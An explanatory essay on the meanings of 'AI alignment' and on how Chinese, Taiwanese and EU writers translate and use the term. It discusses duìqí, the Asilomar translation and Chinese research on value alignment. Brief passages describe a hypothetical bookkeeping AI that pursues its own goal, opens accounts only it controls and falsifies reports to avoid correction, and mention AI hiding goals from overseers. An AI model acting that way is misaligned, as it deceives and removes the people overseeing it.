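# How "AI alignment" is translated and used in Chinese, European and other non-English discourse

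## What "alignment" means in English and how a technical term enters another language

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. The phrase took hold in English in the mid-2010s, among a small group of researchers who worried about AI systems far more capable than people, and has since spread into product documents, conference programmes and law. Some writers in other languages borrow the English word, while others translate it, as in mainland China, where the term is duìqí, literally bringing things level or into line. European Union policy mostly does without an equivalent and refers to "trustworthy AI". These choices may affect what readers think the problem is, and perhaps also how governments understand one another when they negotiate about AI risk. Comparing them requires some knowledge of the English term, whose own meaning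 is not fully settled.

### One assistant, several senses

Suppose the owner of a furniture company tells an AI assistant to keep the books and hold down costs. The assistant can read invoices, enter them in the ledger, pay suppliers and move money between the company's bank accounts. What would it mean to call this assistant aligned?

Alignment might mean that an AI assistant tries to do what its owner wants. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose a company buys timber from two firms with nearly identical names, and its assistant pays the wrong one. The assistant is still aligned by this definition, because it was trying to do what the owner wanted and got a fact wrong. Knowing more about the suppliers would make it a better assistant without making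 it more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what a "motive" is in an AI system.

Plenty of engineers would still call the wrong payment an alignment failure. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) call this looser conception "task reliability" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Under this conception, an AI is aligned if it does what we want and misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output possible, regardless of its motive. So "doing what the operator intends" already covers two standards, and the mistaken payment fails task reliability even though it passes the test of motive.

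Now suppose the assistant works out which suppliers are too small to sue and pays them three months late. The owner is delighted. The assistant has understood and followed its instructions, but many people would still say that something is wrong with it. They want value alignment, which means matching human values and not only the wishes of one user. The nearest ideal in Jha and colleagues is "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. One firm that pays late is a nuisance, but ten thousand firms running the same assistant could put small timber yards out of business. An engineer would miss this harm by examining only the model, so the assistant's effects on society have to be inspected too.

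In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Asilomar AI Principles, which include the principle that highly autonomous systems should align with human values. For *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers who had signed the principles. Stefano Ermon of Stanford expected people from different cultures and social backgrounds to hold very different opinions about what those values are. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville added that even the values people share change over time.

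A third sense of "alignment" concerns power. Training might leave a far more capable bookkeeping assistant with a goal of its own, such as keeping the reported cash balance as high as possible. People who could correct it or switch it off would then be obstacles, so it might open accounts that only it can operate and keep the monthly reports looking normal until nobody can intervene. Jha and colleagues call the corresponding ideal "takeover avoidance", and count a system as misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The bookkeeping example is simplified, since researchers who use the word this way mostly have in mind future systems that outthink people in every field and would therefore have reason to hide their goals.

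This last worry is close to the word's original meaning. According to the AI researcher David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, "alignment" first referred to the hard technical problem of building an AI so well matched to your interests that you can delegate to it without fear that it will act against you. Most AI researchers ignored the problem until GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it could continue a list of fruit with French translations, but it did not follow instructions. Further training fixed that, and researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want.

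The word then became the name of a stage in production. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and at the end put filters around it (safeguarding). *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM's research division, describes how the steps in between are now called alignment. They include fine-tuning, which adjusts the model with further examples or with rewards for good answers, and the big developers usually use them to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Jha and colleagues file fine-tuning under task reliability. That seems right as a description of its aim, but a developer can complete the step without achieving the aim. A software vendor could truthfully tell the furniture company that its accounts model had gone through alignment, regardless of how the model then treated the timber yards.

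Jha and colleagues go further and argue that the ideals compete. Fixing an assistant that sometimes invents invoices makes accounts more accurate and means fewer people are chased for money they do not owe. Someone worried about takeover may object, because the fix can also make the system more competent, more aware of its situation and better at deceiving its overseers, unless specific countermeasures come with it. Jha and colleagues argue this conceptually and do not measure how often such conflicts occur. They also grant that some work, such as filtering training data, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness without making the system much less reliable at its tasks. They seem too quick to conclude from these trade-offs that no single ideal could unite the three, since people want cars to be both light and strong and have no trouble with the idea of a good car. The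 weaker claim, that English speakers use one word for different things, is hard to dispute. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), an earlier essay that grew out of the same thinking, lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem", including making AI reasoning intelligible to people and protecting human agency.

### How a term gets into another language

The computer mouse is a simpler case. Urdu uses the loanword "mouse", a foreign word taken over by its sound and pronounced a little differently. The native word *chooha* means a rat and would sound funny in a technical context, according to a language column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. German speakers instead gave their own word *Maus* a second meaning. This is a calque, a native word used for an idea from abroad. Persian and Arabic also have near-literal translations of "mouse", according to the same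 column.

Calques vary in how closely they follow the original. *The variation of calques in European languages* (Rodríguez González and Knospe, 2019) sorts them into four types. The German *Maus* is a semantic calque, an existing word that took on a new meaning, the computer mouse. *Kreditkarte* translates "credit card" part by part, while *Wechselwähler* is a freer translation of "floating voter". The French *ordinateur* is not modelled on the form of "computer", and linguists call it a loan creation.

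People can also keep using an expression they already have for a related idea instead of adopting the foreign term. This falls outside the four types because, strictly speaking, nothing has been borrowed. It is also easy to miss, since a search for translations of "alignment" will not find a debate that uses another name.

A calque, rather than a borrowing, is a plausible choice when the English word would mean nothing to the intended readers. Attitudes to English also matter. Rodríguez González and Knospe describe present-day German as generally welcoming to English words and French language policy as stricter, but they warn that nobody can be certain why speakers prefer one form. Sometimes a few determined people decide which words a language adopts. Around 1900 the German purist Hermann Dunger listed replacements for English sporting terms, including 84 for football, and clubs could hang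 the lists on the wall. Most of his football terms are still standard in Germany, but comparable proposals in Spain in the 1960s had no such effect.

Each route has a drawback for the reader. A loanword may be puzzling, but it looks foreign, so readers at least know to look it up. A calque looks native, so readers may take it in its everyday sense without realizing it is a technical term. This hardly matters for the computer mouse, because anyone can point to the device, but alignment is not a visible object, so newcomers have to get much more of the meaning from the word.

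### Reading a translation backwards

Back-translation, which puts a translated phrase literally back into the original language, lets someone who does not read the other language see part of what a translator did. The German word for "floating voter", *Wechselwähler*, comes back as "change voter", which describes switching instead of floating. A literal back-translation is evidence of what the parts of a word mean, but only weak evidence of what people have in mind when they use it. *Culebrón*, a Spanish word for a soap opera, comes back as "long snake", after the winding plot, but Spanish viewers presumably seldom think of snakes when they use it, just as English viewers seldom think of soap.

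Parallel texts, versions of one document in several languages, are better evidence because the occasion and the intended message stay the same while the wording changes. Conn's article on the Asilomar principle, for example, has versions in Chinese, German, Japanese and Russian. In English, the principle requires that the goals and behaviour of AI systems "can be assured to align with human values". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who otherwise agreed with it, thought "assured" might be too strong and would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, wanted to delete "highly" from "highly autonomous" so that the principle would also cover less autonomous systems. A translator who chose a softer verb than "assured" would have brought the principle closer to Bengio's preferred wording, perhaps without knowing that the word was disputed.

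### Four questions for any rendering

"Aligned" describes a relation between two things, so Jha and colleagues ask of any use of the word what someone is aligning and what it has to match. When the word enters another language, it is also useful to ask who chooses the target and whether the word itself suggests danger.

A sentence that the furniture company might read in a brochure, "Our accounting model is well aligned," leaves all four questions open. The claim could be about the model's answers, its hidden goals or the whole service as customers use it. The target could be the owner's instructions, the vendor's policy, the law or some idea of human values. A reader can't tell from the sentence who picked that target, or that the opposite of "well aligned" might be worse than a messy ledger. Each sense of the word would give different answers. Jha and colleagues answer the first two questions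 explicitly for their three ideals, and answers to the other two follow fairly directly from the definitions.

| Sense | What has to line up | With what | Who chooses the target | Danger in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions | The developer | A poor product |
| Social judiciousness | The system in actual use | An outside moral or social standard | Disputed | Harm to groups or to society |
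| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very capable future systems | Any goals that exclude a takeover | A minor issue, since almost nobody wants a takeover | People lose control |
| Training step | The model's responses | Usually helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | The company that trains it | None in particular |

Specialists don't fill these gaps either. In Language Log's *Alignment*, the linguist Mark Liberman (2025) reproduces a call for papers for a special track on alignment at AAAI, a large AI conference. Its eight topics include modelling human preferences, security against malicious users, government regulation and the control of superintelligence. Legal texts can be just as open-ended. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent", which partly answers the second question without specifying which humans. Jha and colleagues complain that an auditor working from the Act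 could not tell whether to look for demographic bias or for a system's ability to copy itself.

"Alignment" sounds less dangerous than the term Christiano used before it. He had earlier spoken of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and switched after some people expressed concern about that phrase. "Control" is slightly broader, since it also covers measures such as locking an AI inside a secure computer, but the terms differ more in tone. Even a newcomer can tell from "control problem" that something might get out of hand, while "alignment" brings to mind car wheels or office politeness. One reader of Liberman's post, who works in tech, recalled taking a worry to a manager and hearing "I am totally aligned with you".

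LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that "alignment" has a friendly tone in public and policy debate, where it evokes moral harmony between AI and human values, but usually means something narrower in technical work, such as training on people's stated preferences. This lets developers suggest moral harmony while committing only to the narrower goal. Krueger likewise finds that the common confusions about the word all make the situation look better than it is. Neither LaCroix and colleagues nor Krueger tested this on readers, so we don't know how much the word reassures people.

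Varshney and colleagues call "alignment" an "empty signifier", a word with no underlying meaning. LaCroix and colleagues instead see it as a word with several plausible meanings at once, which would make it harder to translate. An empty word can be translated as almost anything, but a word with several meanings rarely has a counterpart with exactly the same set, so a translation will probably lose some of them. A translator who tries to help by writing "value alignment" where the English has only "alignment" chooses a meaning on the author's behalf.

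## How duìqí became the Chinese word for alignment

One of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 has the heading "Value Alignment". An early translator wrote this as 价值归属 (jiàzhí guīshǔ), roughly "value belonging", and did not use duìqí (对齐) anywhere in the document. A translator in mainland China would now probably write 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí).

### The Asilomar principles in Chinese

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) links to a Chinese version. An undated handout on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, also headed *Asilomar AI Principles*, gives the English text with a Chinese translation but doesn't name the translator. At least one Chinese translation existed by June 2019, when the blog post *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019) mentioned one. The handout's wording probably dates from between 2017 and June 2019.

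| English | Chinese | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| "Value Alignment" (heading of principle 10) | 价值归属 | Value belonging |
| "align with human values" (principle 10) | 与人类的价值观相一致 | Be consistent with humanity's outlook on values |
| "What set of values should AI be aligned with" (principle 2) | 人工智能应该归属于什么样的价值体系 | What kind of value system should AI belong to |
| "compatible with ideals of human dignity" (principle 11) | 和人类尊严……的理想相一致 | Be consistent with the ideals of human dignity |

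Guīshǔ means ownership or membership. Lawyers use it when they ask who owns a flat, and with one more character it means a sense of belonging. In both languages, the system's goals and behaviour have to line up with a target, but the target is slightly different in Chinese. The last character of 价值观 means a view or outlook, so the AI has to be consistent with how humanity sees values. A "set of values" became a "value system", which sounds more organized, as if several complete systems already existed and AI had to join one.

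A bigger difference is that the translation doesn't imply that anyone does the aligning. An AI that has to be aligned needs someone to align it, even if the English doesn't mention them, but a child can belong to a family without anyone having adjusted the child. Belonging is also mostly a matter of yes or no, while alignment has degrees and can be corrected, as when a mechanic adjusts a wheel that is slightly off. A Chinese reader who met the problem under this heading would have had little reason to think of it as an engineering task.

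Like "alignment", neither Chinese phrase suggests danger. But the translator did suggest danger in principle 1, by translating "undirected intelligence" as intelligence that is not under human control.

The Chinese translation of principle 10 does not soften "assured", which Yoshua Bengio found too strong. It says the design should ensure (应该确保) that the system's goals and behaviour are consistent with human values. The translation uses the same word for "consistent" in principle 11, where the English has only "compatible". Compatibility is a weaker demand, since two people can have compatible plans without having the same plan. Someone reading only the Chinese might wonder why alignment and compatibility needed separate principles.

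The translation is rough, so none of these choices is strong evidence on its own. "Rights" in principle 11 became 权力 (power) instead of 权利 (rights), which sounds the same. Principle 19's warning against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI became a warning against assumptions that are too high, which a reader could take as advice not to expect too much of AI. "Value belonging" may have been one hurried person's guess, but a translator who knew of a standard word for alignment would probably have used it, so the phrase is weak evidence that there wasn't one yet.

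### From belonging to lining up

Few people in China worked on alignment in those years, and a handful of translators and organizers may have greatly influenced the vocabulary. Around 2022, Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan) ran what it described as the country's first lecture series on AI alignment. The speakers included Paul Christiano and David Krueger, whose accounts of the English word differ, and the writer Brian Christian. Concordia also translated several English works on alignment into Chinese.

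*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), posted in April 2023 by a pseudonymous writer in China, described local forums where most posts were in English and people mainly repeated or translated Western concepts. Anyuan was the only significant AI safety group Lao Mein could name. One commenter fairly complained that the post contained almost no evidence. It also covers only the community around those forums, not university laboratories.

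*关于数字心灵和社会的命题*, a translation by Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI, shows that the vocabulary was only partly settled. The original is a list of propositions about digital minds by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It cites work from October 2021, so the translation cannot be older than that. Zhu translates the AI alignment problem as 人工智能对齐问题 and usually describes an AI with the wrong aims as 未对齐 ("not aligned"), but once calls a very powerful AI 未结盟 ("not allied"). A passage about agents who want what their employers want uses 一致 ("consistent").

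Software probably did some of the translation. Moral philosophers call a being whose interests count a "patient", and beings with an unusually high moral status "super-patients". In Zhu's text, "super-patients" became 超级耐心者, which means people with a great deal of patience. The "not allied" AI looks like a similar mistranslation, since the online dictionary WordReference gives 不结盟 for the "non-alignment" of neutral states. Software may also have produced duìqí, so the text is better evidence that the vocabulary was unsettled than of which term Chinese researchers preferred.

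By 2024 the word was common in academic titles. *企业人工智能价值对齐* (Wang 王, Zhang 张 and Zhu 朱, 2026) reviews research on AI value alignment in companies and lists 23 Chinese-language works among its main references. Twelve of these have duìqí in the title: one from 2023, four from 2024, five from 2025 and two from 2026. The journal received the review in early April 2026, so the count for that year is partial. The list is short and selective, and reviewers who look for duìqí will miss older articles that discuss the same problem under another name. The counts are therefore better evidence of when the word caught on than of when Chinese scholars took up the problem.

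Liu Yongmou, a professor who has written critically about alignment, attributes duìqí's wider popularity to OpenAI's internal conflict, presumably the November 2023 crisis in which the board dismissed Sam Altman and soon reinstated him. Liu's argument comes third-hand from *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a Chinese practitioner's blog post that includes a summary by GPT-4 and that Gemini then translated into English. The conflict may have introduced the word to newspaper readers, but computer scientists were already using it. The oldest of the twelve titles, an article by Yi Xiaoyuan and Xie Xing on aligning large models with moral values, appeared in the September 2023 issue of a computing journal, two months before the crisis.

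Liu also quotes a book on the subject, which the English version of the blog post identifies as *Human Compatible*, "likely referring to Stuart Russell's work". The book is almost certainly Christian (2020), *The Alignment Problem*. The quoted definition is Christian's, and the post gives 2020 as the year of publication, while Russell's book came out in 2019. The Chinese edition of Christian's book is titled 人机对齐, "human–machine alignment", which Gemini apparently mistranslated as *Human Compatible*.

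"Superalignment", OpenAI's 2023 name for the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people, was translated part by part into Chinese as 超级对齐 (chāojí duìqí). By 2025, duìqí was familiar enough for a laboratory to use it in its name. In *由“心”及“智”*, the psychologists Jin (晋) and Liu (刘) (2025) list among their affiliations a Beijing key laboratory for AI safety and superalignment at Beijing Normal University.

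Some disagreement remains over how to translate the "value" in "value alignment". Jin and Liu write 价值观对齐, with the extra character 观 for "outlook". Wang and colleagues cite them among the authors whose wording they would like to see standardized, because they think the lack of a uniform term makes it harder to develop the concept in China. The shorter form, 价值对齐, has the drawback that 价值 also means economic value. In a management journal, the same two characters appear in "value chain" and "value creation", so a business reader could think 价值对齐 is partly about profit.

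### What the two characters suggest

Duì (对) can mean to face, to match or to check one thing against another, and on its own it is the everyday word for "correct". Qí (齐) means even, level or neat. Together they describe bringing things level. Chinese word processors use duìqí in their menus, where 左对齐 is "align left", and WordReference gives it as a translation of "alignment" for straight lines in architecture and for the parts of a circuit. So duìqí is an old word that gained a new meaning in AI, as the German *Maus* did when it came to mean a computer mouse. 超级对齐 ("superalignment") is a compound that translates each part of the English word, as *Kreditkarte* does for "credit card".

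Duìqí is more concrete than "value belonging" because it suggests a practical task, like straightening a crooked margin. Machine translation researchers also used the word before the current debate, in 词对齐 ("word alignment"), their term for matching words across two languages. That familiarity may have helped duìqí become the Chinese term for AI alignment, though this is a guess.

Duìqí also combines easily with other words, which guīshǔ probably would not do. Wang and colleagues sort the research into twelve kinds of duìqí, including technical, normative, internal, external, top-down and bottom-up.

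The typesetting image is less helpful for understanding what AI should be aligned to. A left-aligned paragraph has one visible, undisputed margin, but people's values are neither so clear nor so settled. A reader who pictures a margin may assume that the target is already fixed and only the AI has to move. The English word has this problem too, but "alignment" can also mean taking sides, as when countries align with a great power, which at least suggests that there are sides to take. Chinese uses a different word for alliances, 结盟, so duìqí lacks this suggestion. It probably also conveys less of the moral harmony that LaCroix and colleagues hear in the English.

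"Misalignment" also loses some of its meaning in translation. The English prefix suggests that something has gone wrong, but Wang and colleagues translate the word as 不对齐, which just means "not aligned" and could describe a system that nobody has yet aligned.

Many Chinese office workers know duìqí from meetings. Yi Fangxing's *Trained, Tamed, Coined*, a report on the jargon of Chinese internet companies, explains that 我们对齐一下 ("Let's get aligned") means making sure both parties have the same information. One employee, Liu Feifei, received a message from her department head that the team wanted to "align the water level", which meant sharing and synchronizing data. She took it literally and wondered why everyone had to keep the same amount of water in their cups.

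English speakers also talk about "aligning" at work, so Chinese readers are not unusual in associating the AI term with office meetings. In the office, duìqí can be mutual, since either of two colleagues who "align" may change their mind. The word doesn't require that only the AI adapt, and Wang and colleagues accordingly describe alignment in two directions. They distinguish the two by adding 向, "towards", and write of AI aligning towards people and of people aligning towards AI, for example through training that teaches staff to work with it. Without "towards", a Chinese sentence can be unclear about who adapts to whom.

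### The words it displaced

The Asilomar translation's word 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent") is still in use, but it has moved from the principle itself to explanations of 价值对齐. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call value alignment the dominant approach in the ethical governance of AI and explain it as using technical means to keep AI systems consistent with human values. This is close to the handout's wording of principle 10. A reader new to 价值对齐 may therefore learn its meaning from the word it replaced. Yīzhì describes a result, whereas duìqí can also describe the process of achieving it.

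校准 (jiàozhǔn, "calibrate") was a plausible alternative. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, a Chinese article from 2024, says in its English abstract that countries are exploring value alignment to "better calibrate" large models. Calibrating a kitchen scale requires a weight you already trust, so jiàozhǔn would have raised the question of what standard to use more sharply than duìqí does. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, with "dynamic calibration" referring to the adjustments a company makes in response to feedback once an AI system is in use.

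协同 (xiétóng, "working together") is also used alongside duìqí. Wang and colleagues use it for cooperation between the companies, governments, outside reviewers, developers and users involved in aligning a system. As a translation of "alignment", it would have made the AI sound like a partner, and partners can cooperate well even when they want different things.

Wang and colleagues are unusual in arguing for duìqí over words with similar meanings. They compare it with 契合 (fit), 匹配 (match), 协调 (coordinate) and 整合 (integrate), and conclude that only duìqí stresses a continuing process of adjustment. Their evidence comes from management research on matching a company's computer systems to its strategy, where "alignment" was an established term before the AI debate.

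The argument isn't very convincing as an account of the word. The management studies Wang and colleagues cite for it are largely in English, and by their own account early work in that field treated alignment as a fairly fixed state. A left-aligned paragraph doesn't need continuing adjustment either. In their own definition of AI value alignment, a system's goals and outputs should "fit" (契合) human intentions and values through two-way "coordination" (协调). They seem to want Chinese researchers to adopt the contrast, but most writers probably do not hear it.

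### "Alignment" in Party English

Readers of translated Chinese political texts may have seen "alignment" used for a different word, 看齐 (kànqí). The Communist Party expects its members to have 看齐意识 (kànqí yìshí), or "alignment consciousness", the fourth of its "Four Consciousnesses". Kànqí is a drill command for soldiers to look along their row and move until they are in line. In a December 2015 speech about Party schools, Xi Jinping quoted Mao Zedong's 1945 remark that a troop is often out of line and needs the command repeated.

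Official English rarely uses "alignment" here. In the official translation, *Keep in Line with the CPC Central Committee* (Xi, 2021), the schools must raise their "awareness of keeping in line", and Mao's soldiers "dress" their ranks. "Alignment" appears there only once, where Xi says that unity in political stance, theory and practice is harder to achieve than a straight row. A note in China Daily's *Keep Matters of National Significance to the Fore* (2026) explains the fourth consciousness as acting in accordance with the Central Committee's requirements.

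The phrase "alignment awareness" comes from a translation of Xi's *Summary of the Party's Historical Experience to Strengthen the Party's Political Construction* published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. It renders Mao's maxim as "Alignment is the principle, deviations are real life", while the official version begins "Maintaining order is the principle". Someone who knew only the CSIS translation might suspect that Chinese AI researchers had taken their term from military drill.

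None of these translations has anything to do with AI, and the Chinese words are different. Kànqí and duìqí share the character for "level", as many unrelated words do. They also differ in meaning, because soldiers who kànqí line up on a marker who stands still, whereas colleagues who duìqí may both move. If shared wording were enough, yīzhì would be a better candidate, since Xi also tells young officials to stay highly "consistent" (一致) with the Central Committee, but the word is too ordinary to prove a link. That would take evidence that Chinese readers think of the drill command when they read about AI.

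### Taiwan

People in Taiwan write duìqí in traditional characters, as 對齊. A glossary by VoiceTube, a Taiwanese site for people learning English, translates "align" as either 對齊 or 結盟 ("to form an alliance"). Zhu's translation varied between the same two words. The glossary shows which everyday words are available, but not which one Taiwanese AI researchers prefer.

Taiwan's policy differs more clearly on who should decide what AI should be aligned with. In May 2023 its Ministry of Digital Affairs joined a project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an international nongovernmental organization. In *Alignment Assemblies*, the ministry says it aims for the use of AI to be consistent with "the people's interests" and hopes to reach a public consensus on what people need from AI and which risks worry them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues more bluntly in the subtitle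 of *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that citizens, not corporations, should decide what "aligned" means.

The ministry's page and Tang's essay are both in English, for readers abroad, so they are better evidence of Taiwanese policy than of Taiwanese Chinese usage. They do show that the target of alignment can be narrower than human values in general. In an earlier conversation, Tang described plans for two local assemblies where people would judge how to align a powerful AI "to the societal norm". The organizers would then use the results to build a low-rank adaptor, a small add-on that changes how an existing model behaves without retraining all of it, and test whether the AI could steer itself by the assemblies' decisions.

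## What Chinese researchers and critics mean by value alignment

Like their English-speaking colleagues, Chinese computer scientists who write about alignment mostly want an AI system that does what people intend and respects their values. Philosophers, psychologists and essayists in China spend more time on what AI should be aligned with. They disagree about whose values it should follow, and a few doubt that aligning it with human values is a sensible goal.

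### Four goals from Peking University

A group at Peking University surveyed the field at length in English in *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Four of them presented a shorter paper in Chinese, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), at a conference in Taiyuan in July 2024. Both papers define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and both say it concerns a system's goals more than its abilities.

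The group gives alignment four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). A robust system keeps behaving as intended when circumstances change or someone tries to trick it. An interpretable system lets people follow its reasoning, and a controllable one lets them correct it or switch it off. Ethicality means upholding human norms and values, for example by not being biased against particular groups. Most of the Chinese terms are built from native words, as in 可控性 (kěkòngxìng, "controllability"), but 鲁棒性 (lǔbàngxìng, "robustness") borrows the sound of the English "robust".

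Only ethicality is directly about values. The bookkeeping assistant that pays small timber yards three months late could be robust, interpretable and fully under its owner's control. Ji and colleagues reserve "value alignment" for matching AI with moral considerations rather than neutral preferences about how to carry out a task. They add in a footnote that other researchers use the term for alignment in general.

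Intentions and values can also conflict. They write that an AI that obeys a malicious user is aligned with that user but not with "universally held human values". Their definition includes both intentions and values without ranking them, so a company whose product follows only one of the two could still claim to meet half of the definition.

The wording differs a little between the two versions.

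| English survey | Chinese paper | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| "behave in line with human intentions and values" (definition) | 与人类的意图和价值观相一致 | Be consistent with humanity's intentions and outlook on values |
| "behave in line with human intentions and values" (opening question on goals) | 与人类价值和意图对齐 | Aligned with human values and intentions |
| "remain subject to human oversight and intervention" (controllability) | 始终受到人类监督和约束 | Always be under human supervision and constraint |
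| "based on the evaluation and monitoring of the systems" (when to revise requirements) | 根据实际需要或社会道德的变化 | According to practical needs or changes in social morality |

Controllability sounds slightly stricter in Chinese because the Chinese version refers to constraint, which is continuous, while the other version refers to intervention, which is occasional. The difference is small, since both versions then discuss correcting errors promptly. The Chinese paper also discusses superalignment under controllability.

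The group describes alignment as a cycle in which developers train a system, test it in use and revise their requirements for the next round. Changes in social morality matter because they can change those requirements. If a society's view of animal welfare changes, for example, a system that met last year's requirements may need more training even though it works as it did before.

Both versions cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys in 20 countries identified ten values that people recognize across cultures. Both call this kind of research a solid foundation for deciding what to align AI with. The English survey warns that the studies "may not maintain strong universality across different times and cultures", but the Chinese paper leaves this warning out. Ji and colleagues may have done so to save space, since the Chinese paper is much shorter and sends readers to the English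 survey for details.

The English survey's authors include researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, so it isn't a purely Chinese document either. Other English-language researchers have used its four goals. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), for example, suggests that an AI able to model the effects of its own actions could better explain why a plan might threaten a human value.

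Some Chinese computer scientists give morality a more central place in value alignment. Xiong (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, contrasts 智 (zhì, intelligence) with 善 (shàn, goodness) and argues that general AI needs both. Xiong equates value alignment with goodness and thinks research on it has fallen behind. Yi and Xie's *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* uses the term 道德价值观对齐, "moral-values alignment", which makes clear that the values are not economic. In management research, by contrast, Wang Yanfei and colleagues treat value alignment as a way for firms to govern their AI and reduce ethical and security risks.

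### Choosing the target

In *The Goal of AI Value Alignment*, Gan and Peng (2026) propose "natural justice" (自然正义, zìrán zhèngyì) as the single answer to the question of which values to choose. Gan Huaming works for an industry committee on AI and the metaverse, and Peng Zeyu studies politics at Fudan University. In English law, "natural justice" means fair procedure, but Gan and Peng take much of their theory from *Natural Justice* (2005), a book by the game theorist Ken Binmore.

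Gan and Peng start by listing things an AI could be aligned with: a user's instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and personal values; a community's values; and any values on which all humanity agrees. They say we should "obviously" (显然) exclude everything that belongs to one user or one community. They then choose natural justice from the remaining values, which they consider the only moral law that really exists.

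Both steps are hasty. Most people would want a bookkeeping assistant to follow its owner's instructions about bookkeeping, and a shared moral law could set limits on those instructions without replacing them.

Gan and Peng define natural justice as a strategy for a game with an unknown number of rounds. You cooperate in the first round. After that, you reward the other players by cooperating if nobody defected in the previous round, and punish them by not cooperating if one of them did. If you defected by mistake, you make amends by cooperating, whatever the others did.

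Making amends keeps one mistake from causing repeated retaliation. Suppose the furniture company's assistant accidentally fails to pay a timber yard. Under plain tit for tat, where each side copies the other's last move, the yard withholds timber in the next round while the assistant pays. Then the assistant withholds payment while the yard delivers, and they can alternate like this forever. Under Gan and Peng's rules, the yard also withholds timber once and the assistant pays anyway. The yard's refusal doesn't count as defection because it was a deserved punishment, so both cooperate in the round after that. Game theorists call the two-player version "contrite tit for tat".

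The strategy extends to third parties. Players treat every similar game involving any of them as part of one long game, so a second yard should also refuse to deal with the assistant until it makes amends.

"Cooperating" has a technical meaning here. The players need an arrangement that none of them can improve on by changing strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium). It must also be impossible to make one player better off without making another worse off (Pareto efficiency). Among the arrangements that pass, they choose the one that gives everybody the same weighted gain:

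w₁(x₁ − d₁) = w₂(x₂ − d₂) = … = wₙ(xₙ − dₙ)

Here x is what a player gets from the arrangement, d is what the player has without it, and w is a weight that makes different players' gains comparable. If the company and the yard have equal weights and share an extra $12,000 a year, each gains $6,000. If the yard's weight is twice the company's, the yard gains $4,000 and the company $8,000.

So a great deal depends on the weights. Gan and Peng say that culture sets them in human societies, and ask what would set them in a society of people and AI agents. One option they raise is each player's share of the total current payoff. Taken literally, this would oddly favor a new AI agent with nothing. Its weight would be zero, so the weighted gains could be equal only if it received the whole surplus.

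Gan and Peng then apply three tests from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. One test is whether natural justice could be a global overlapping consensus, which people of different cultures could all accept. They find its parts in the Chinese classics: cooperation in Mozi's advice to love others as oneself, reciprocity in Confucius's advice to repay kindness with kindness, and making amends in a line in the *Book of Changes* about correcting one's faults. They admit that scholars dispute whether "others" in Confucius means everyone or only the upper classes, and they take it to mean everyone.

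The other tests are hypothetical. Gan and Peng infer that people would choose natural justice if they did not know their position in society, and that it would win a vote by a wide margin. They polled no one and predict the vote from the consensus they have already argued for. Old Chinese sayings are fairly good evidence that reciprocity has a long history in China, but weaker evidence that the whole world would accept this particular formula.

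The biggest difficulty is one of Gan and Peng's own open questions, whether AI agents would still follow natural justice if they became so powerful that nothing people did could affect the outcome. The threat of punishment keeps the arrangement stable, and people could no longer carry it out. Gan and Peng don't answer the question, although they say the choice of target matters most for AI at or above the human level.

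Jin and Liu, the Beijing Normal University psychologists, are less ambitious. They first define value alignment as guiding AI by goals, preferences or moral principles set by "a certain person or group" (某个人或某个群体), a definition they credit to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They then give a broader definition from Gabriel, under which the target could also be widely accepted values, objective ethical standards or whatever the designers would intend if they were wiser and better informed. An AI that faithfully served a criminal gang would be value-aligned by the textbook definition, but it would meet few of the other targets Gabriel lists.

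Jin and Liu conclude that no single rule is right for every AI, because cultures give different priority to the same moral concerns. They think each system's target should suit its job and social setting, and be built on some rules based on universal human values. They want researchers to observe what people prefer, as the Moral Machine experiment did. It collected judgements about self-driving cars from people in more than 200 countries and territories, and found both agreement and cultural differences. They acknowledge that psychology can't settle which preferences are right.

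The philosopher Xu Yingjin, in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the human–machine alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), looks for a way to keep harmless cultural differences while removing prejudice. Xu distinguishes 前见 (qiánjiàn, "preconception") from 偏见 (piānjiàn, "prejudice"). A preconception becomes a prejudice when someone clings to it despite striking counterexamples. Developers could test for that without a list of approved opinions, but a cruel belief would pass if its holder had never met a counterexample.

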